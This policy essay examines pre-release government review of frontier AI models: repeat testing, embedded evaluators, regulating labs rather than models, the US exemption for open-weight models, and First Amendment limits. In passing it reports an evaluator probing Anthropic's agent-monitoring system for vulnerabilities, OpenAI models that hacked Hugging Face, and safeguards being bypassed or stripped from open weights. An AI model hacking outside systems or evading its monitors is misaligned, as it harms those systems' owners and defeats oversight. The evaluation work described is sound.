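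That review needn't repeat every test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, suggests targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when core behavior or physical authority changes. It would tie each change to the safety claims affected. For Heron's new tools, officials would probably rerun the hacking tests and skip the biology ones. Of the repairs, this one takes the least work, but it relies on the lab to report changes honestly and misses any danger that appears without a change.

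### Testing all year

Third Way's Sexton wants evaluations to run throughout a model's development and after its release, because a finding that a model is safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact." Regular tests with the latest attacks might have found the September bypass in August. They would also catch changes that the lab didn't think worth reporting.

Repeat testing would mainly require more people. If testing 20 models once a year takes about 18 testers, four full tests of each would take about 73. If each of the three repeat tests needed only a quarter of the work, the total would be about 32, still slightly more than CAISI's entire staff.

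More tests of the finished product would show little about how the lab uses it internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) want labs to report what their internal models can do, how they use them, what safeguards they have and who is in charge. Labs could include some of this in the private periodic reports that laws in California, New York and the European Union call for. Reports take few resources, but a lab can't report problems it has missed.

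### Evaluators in the building

An outside auditor based at the lab might find changes made to a model after its clearance. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues proposed placing auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Amodei has since promised to host evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman has committed OpenAI to giving them employee-like access.

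*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the two trials so far. In March one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had come to hack Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Assessors who work inside a company evidently still need enough time and access.

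Charnock and colleagues therefore want the arrangement to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. Such an evaluator could have looked at Heron in January. This is the only fix discussed here that would let an outsider see internal use directly.

It also places the greatest burden on the labs. Evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and might later work for a rival. They may find something that gets the company sued. Their questions also take up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they join a competitor. These all seem reasonable, although a tightly supervised evaluator may see less.

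The larger weakness is that an evaluator has no power to stop anything. Under this plan, serious concerns would go to the company's board, and to the government only if the board failed to address them. An evaluator could warn in February that Heron was poorly monitored, and the lab could keep using it. A law could require the evaluator to tell the reviewing agency and the board at the same time, but engineers might then be less open with the evaluator working beside them.

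### Regulating the lab instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think much of this trouble comes from regulating models. If a law applies to new models, somebody has to decide what counts as new, and labs often build models by adjusting or combining old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

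They compare AI labs with banks, which the law supervises as a whole because a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Under similar supervision, a covered lab might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, including in models it was still training. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

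Heron would be covered from the day its training started. Nobody would have to decide whether the November version was a new model, or count the operations used to train it. The FRONTIER Act's tiers work partly this way, since they sort developers by revenue and spending.

But officials and labs would still argue over the July upgrade, because someone has to judge whether web access and the ability to run programs amount to a "substantial" gain. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities remain hard to measure. Their approach has some value because it removes the argument about definitions, but officials and labs could still disagree about how dangerous a model is.

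A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. The threshold's proponents answer that courts and bank regulators know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious. They admit that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models from companies well below the threshold. This gap, which the FRONTIER Act's tiers share, could become the approach's main drawback as models get cheaper to build.

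Regulating the company also doesn't settle whether anyone can block a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants get, but do not choose one.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

All these repairs work only if the lab still controls the model. If the lab hosts Heron, it can fix the September flaw for every customer at once, remove the July tools or turn the model off, as Anthropic did with its models in June. Turning it off stops further use, but it doesn't undo an attack that has already happened, and it hurts customers who rely on the model.

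Suppose the lab publishes Heron's weights on August 1 instead. The lab's September fix wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded. An agreement with the lab wouldn't bind those people, and an evaluator at the lab wouldn't see what they did with the model.

Publishing weights resembles a CFIUS transaction more than hosted access does, because it happens on a particular day and the file stays the same afterward, so a single review suits it fairly well. But officials get only one chance, so they would have to test Heron with its safeguards removed and good tools attached, and guess what people might add later. The May clearance for hosted access can't replace that review.

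### Which parts of CFIUS survive?

The first review can stay much as it is, with a notice, a deadline and a decision, but the approval would cover only one version of the model, for certain uses. Mitigation agreements suit changing models best, as long as the lab keeps control of the weights. They already bind a company instead of a product, so the government could sign one agreement with each lab and add new models to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so the government would need at most ten agreements instead of 40. Each agreement could also cover internal use from the start, so it would apply to the next Heron in January.

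The safe harbor can't work in its current form, because Heron's clearance is out of date in September even though nobody has lied to the government or broken an agreement. An AI law would have to let officials reopen a case after a material change or new evidence about what the model can do.

Developers could fairly object that such a clearance wouldn't protect them from much. Written findings and a rule that officials may restrict only the affected uses would each give them some protection. Officials could, for example, suspend Heron's help with security code until the lab fixed the flaw, without restricting other users' access.

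## What would review do to open models and open research?

A government that wants to stop a dangerous open-weight model has to act before the developer publishes it, so open weights are the strongest case for review before release. Review could also do the most damage here, because many people who could never train a frontier model depend on downloading one.

A safety researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internals, remove a safeguard to study the behavior it suppresses, and repeat the experiment on the same version two years later. With hosted access, the developer decides how much of this to allow and may replace the model before the experiment can be repeated. In an industry letter on open weights, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argued that AI safety may depend on letting more people test models. Cybersecurity defenders also use open weights. Lawfare quotes a company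 that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from an automated attack. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company's systems.

Unfortunately, a criminal can do everything the researcher can, including removing the safeguards.

### From monitoring to an exemption

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, set a threshold for each, and consider acting when a model crossed one. The possible actions included requiring a license before release, banning publication of the weights while still allowing hosted access, and banning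 developers from offering the model to the public at all. NTIA thought such restrictions should require significant evidence of risk. It admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

The Trump administration was friendlier to open models, and the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging them. After the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, companies began to worry about what officials might do next. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign an open letter supporting open-weight AI, on July 24. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signers by August 2 and called the letter an argument against any government instinct to ban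 or limit open weights.

On August 4 officials told AI companies that the new framework would leave open models out. Several news organizations reported this from their own sources:

- Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions.
- Axios reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.
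- The Wall Street Journal's account, by Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, describes an exemption for American open models and names Nvidia as one developer that benefits.

The exempt models include Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, according to SmarterX, an AI education company that cites Reuters. Chinese open models are exempt too, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). The Chinese exemption makes little practical difference, since a voluntary American program could hardly have made a Chinese company take part.

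The exemption may not last. At the same meeting, officials said they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cites a WIRED report from a week later that the White House was preparing to do so. A Chinese summary of the WIRED article, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), adds that a White House official said the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The change does not appear to have been announced by early December.

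### Why exempt the models nobody can recall?

The White House has not published a reason. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office hosted the August meeting, came closest to giving one when he told a security conference that day that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" (Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). He also warned that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). But that argument applies equally to closed models, and the administration still asks for 30 days with those.

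The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption for open models more fully. It argues that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so putting both through the same checkpoint would create paperwork without equal protection. The two do differ, but that is a reason to review open models differently, not to exempt them. A single test before release suits an open model, whose released file doesn't change, better than a hosted model, which its developer can keep updating.

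The exemption looks stranger if two labs each finish a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6. Officials expect to see the model first from the lab that plans to sell hosted access, even though that lab could fix or withdraw it later, but they don't ask to see the model from the lab that plans to post the weights. A leading lab is unlikely to give away its main product just to skip a 30-day test, but a lab that is behind and wants attention has less to lose by doing so.

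A better argument for the exemption is about who ends up controlling AI. If only a few companies sell the best models, everybody else depends on their prices, their rules and their servers staying up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Businesses got a good reason to share that fear in June, when anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight.

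Both sides have a financial stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models. Anthropic sells closed models, which cheap open ones undercut. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing of both kinds. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited and wants tests only for sufficiently powerful ones. The firm finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

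### The three-month gap

Probably the most popular objection to reviewing American open models is that attackers can download Chinese ones instead. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six.

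If the government had blocked Ergo, an attacker could still have downloaded a model about three months more advanced than Ergo. The block would have protected almost nobody, and it would have given American companies that wanted an open model another reason to choose a Chinese one.

This argument works for an American model that is worse than the Chinese one at every dangerous task. Raschka's figures come from general benchmark scores, and a model that trails in mathematics might lead in biology. NTIA's test was marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already available. This risk has to be judged separately for each ability, and against models people can download rather than closed models, whose developers can cut off a user.

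The gap is also a reason to keep reviewing closed models. NTIA called it the "policymaking runway", the time it takes an open model to match a capability that a closed model has reached. If a lab releases a closed model on March 31 and the gap is three months, anyone can download something comparable around June 30. The runway may be longer for hacking. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind, which would give defenders until late September or October. Officials who tested the closed model in March would know roughly what was coming and could tell hospitals and utilities what to fix first. Many would not finish in time, but they would do better than if the warning had come in June.

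Neither number is exact. Developers of open models can tune them to well-known benchmarks, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker on a private software test than its maker's ranking suggested. The labs' internal models are also ahead of their public ones, so a lab may know about a danger well before the runway appears to start.

The six-month figure suggests that the exemption will soon matter under the test that officials described to WIRED. Six months before Raschka's calculation was June 3, and Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, came out on June 9. American open models may therefore be within weeks of the level of general ability at which officials said they would start testing, though they will probably reach that level in hacking later.

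The US government has other ways to deal with Chinese models. Axios reported that the administration has considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department has weighed using its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations, and security agencies have considered an advisory against using the models. These measures might change which models an American bank runs, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who has already downloaded one. Action against distillation could do more, because Chinese labs would take longer to catch up if they learned less from American models.

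### Does review scare people out of publishing?

Opponents of review often say it would have a chilling effect, which means that people would stop doing lawful things for fear of trouble. It is a plausible claim, but people tend to assert it without saying what would count as evidence. It is really at least three claims:

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would publish fewer weights, or publish them later | A developer opens one generation and withholds the next, citing review | None from a review of open models, since there hasn't been one |
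| Foreign researchers would lose access or leave | Projects drop foreign members, or testers lose models | The June directive cut off British testers and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| New companies would stay out | Founders or investors abandon plans because of the rules | Complaints about uncertainty, but no count of abandoned plans |

The second row has the firmest evidence, but the directive was an export order against two hosted models. A review with clear terms for foreign researchers might not have the same effect. The fear is still reasonable because, under the deemed export rule, a laboratory with a Chinese graduate student can't easily tell which conversations about a controlled model would need a license.

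Export controls on encryption have a longer record. In the 1990s the US government required a license to export strong encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, told a court that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", present it at conferences or post it online. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent about three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad, though prosecutors never charged him. American companies also built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use it, long after the rules had ended.

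These harms were real, and the last one fell on people who had never heard of the rules. The controls also failed to keep strong encryption in the United States. PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back in. These are only individual cases, though, and nobody knows how many papers went unwritten. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an encryption algorithm fits on a few pages and anyone competent can write one, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Controls on model weights could therefore work better than controls on encryption did, and would directly affect far fewer people.

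For AI, most of the evidence consists of predictions. The 235 signatures show that many companies fear restrictions, or would profit from having none, but they don't show that anyone has held back a model. SmarterX credits the lack of rules for Meta's release of a new open-weight model within days of the August briefing. Meta must have been preparing that model long before then, so the timing can't show what it would have done under a review.

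According to the summary of WIRED's report, some White House officials fear that a 30-day test would slow open models down. Some also fear that exempting open models would hurt them, because businesses may avoid a model without the official approval its closed competitors have.

If the framework were extended to open models, researchers could study its effect by comparing American open releases before and after the change with Chinese releases, which would face no review in either period. But counting frontier releases wouldn't settle much, because there are so few. If American developers averaged six such models a year, released at random times, they would publish four or fewer in about 28 percent of years by chance. The count would have to fall to one before chance became an unlikely explanation.

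Smaller changes would be easier to detect. Researchers could record how long each developer waits between finishing a model and posting it, whether it publishes the full-sized version or only a smaller one, and how many project members are foreign. The government would need to start collecting these figures before it extends the review in order to have a baseline for comparison.

### Rules that only some companies have read

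Stan reports that more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the September letter asking the White House to publish its framework. They complained that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because most open-source developers had missed the August preview.

The administration can reply that open developers haven't missed much, because the rules don't apply to them. The exemption may even help companies trying to catch up, since they face fewer obstacles (Fortune, 2026). According to the Daily Signal, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing.

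The first reply would be fairly good if the exemption were permanent, but a small company training an open model now may finish it after the rules change, and it has no way to prepare for the new ones. It might also want a review to reassure a bank or a hospital, and Fortune found that even companies working with open weights weren't sure they could submit a model. Large companies don't all face the same burden, either. Meta heard about the rules, but Ramkumar's sources thought it might not have to submit its models.

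The framework is changing, which is a reason to publish each version with a date. Even Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a public records request for the framework. Publishing the procedure and letting any developer, open or closed, volunteer would answer most of this complaint.

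### Are model weights speech?

A mandatory review of open weights would probably be challenged in court. The First Amendment protects publishing, and judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until the government allows it.

The usual starting point is *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, in which a federal judge ruled in 1996 that Bernstein's source code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it could. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that the case is therefore influential but not binding precedent.

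Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. In their reading, the appeals panel did not extend protection to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine rather than a human reader. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can learn what the author thinks by reading billions of numbers.

But there is a decent case that model weights are expressive. Researchers publish them so that colleagues can check a result, just as Bernstein published Snuffle, and some researchers spend their careers studying what weights do. A judge could find that a university's weights are expressive and a company's product isn't, even if the files are nearly identical. No court appears to have settled the question.

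Even if model weights are speech, the government could still regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code was speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The government could defend a rule about whether a model can write working attack code on the same ground, but not a rule about the model's political answers.

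Much would then depend on how the license works. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint:

- An administrative prior restraint is a licensing process with procedural safeguards. They would put approval of model releases here, and think courts would probably allow it.
- A classic prior restraint forbids the speech itself. They would put a rule classifying AI research here. The government could defend it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

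Scher works at MIRI, which wants strict limits on AI, so the paper's optimism about licensing is not surprising. The distinction still matters for anyone designing a review. The standard safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court and prove its case, and the court must be able to rule promptly. Courts demand less of permit systems that don't depend on what the speaker says, and a capability test might count as one. The 1999 panel faulted the encryption licenses largely because they had no firm deadline and no meaningful court review.

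By that standard, a close copy of CFIUS would be the riskiest design. Review could take 105 days, and no court could review the President's decision. S. 5616 would have been better because a developer could presumably have sued, but it included no consequence for a late answer. Rasser's proposal comes closest to meeting the standard. It allows 30 days for review, requires written findings, puts the burden of proof on the government, and makes orders lapse if the government misses a deadline. Congress would still need to add prompt court review.

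Research papers need to be treated separately from model weights. Courts may accept a restraint on releasing weights, but they nearly always reject the kind of restraint that reviewing a paper on a new training method would impose. Reviewing papers would also affect thousands of researchers, while reviewing frontier weights would affect a few companies.

### Narrower designs

The easiest way to spare ordinary research is to review only models that could add a serious danger. A threshold based on model size is a poor way to identify them. NTIA gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. A threshold based on training computation is easier to apply and would exempt nearly every university, but it also goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same resources.

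A capability threshold could use the best model already available for download as its baseline. Suppose that model scored 24 percent on a hacking test such as ExploitBench, and the rule exempted new models that scored less than ten points higher. A model that scored 30 percent could be released immediately, while one that scored 45 percent would need a review. The tests would have to be run with the models' safeguards removed.

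Under this rule, five developers could each beat the last by nine points, raising the best open model's score from 24 percent to 69 percent without a single review. The law would therefore also need a fixed threshold above which every open model gets a review, whatever people can already download. Officials could raise the threshold once Chinese models had passed it and a review no longer protected anyone.

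*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open models should meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbor for genuine, non-commercial research that meets strict criteria. That would protect the right people from liability, but criminals could download dangerous weights as easily from a well-meaning university as from a company. For models above the threshold, an exemption should therefore let researchers study, modify and share them with each other, but not publish the weights. Adapting a model that is already public shouldn't require a new review unless the changes add a dangerous ability.

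Staged release would give researchers some access during the review. A lab might offer hosted access on May 4, give the weights to vetted researchers on June 1, and publish them on August 1 unless officials object in writing. Outsiders would have about three months to attack the model, including two with the weights, and defenders could fix the flaws the model found. The tiered licenses in the 2024 Senate framework could have worked this way. NTIA also suggested structured access for researchers, in which a developer shares a restricted model on set terms.

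Small developers would need help with the first stage, because many can't afford to run a large model for the public. A cloud company or a national laboratory could host it for them. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a vetted researcher. A list of American universities and large labs would be easy to approve, but it would leave out the independent testers and foreign institutes whose work is one of the main arguments for open weights.
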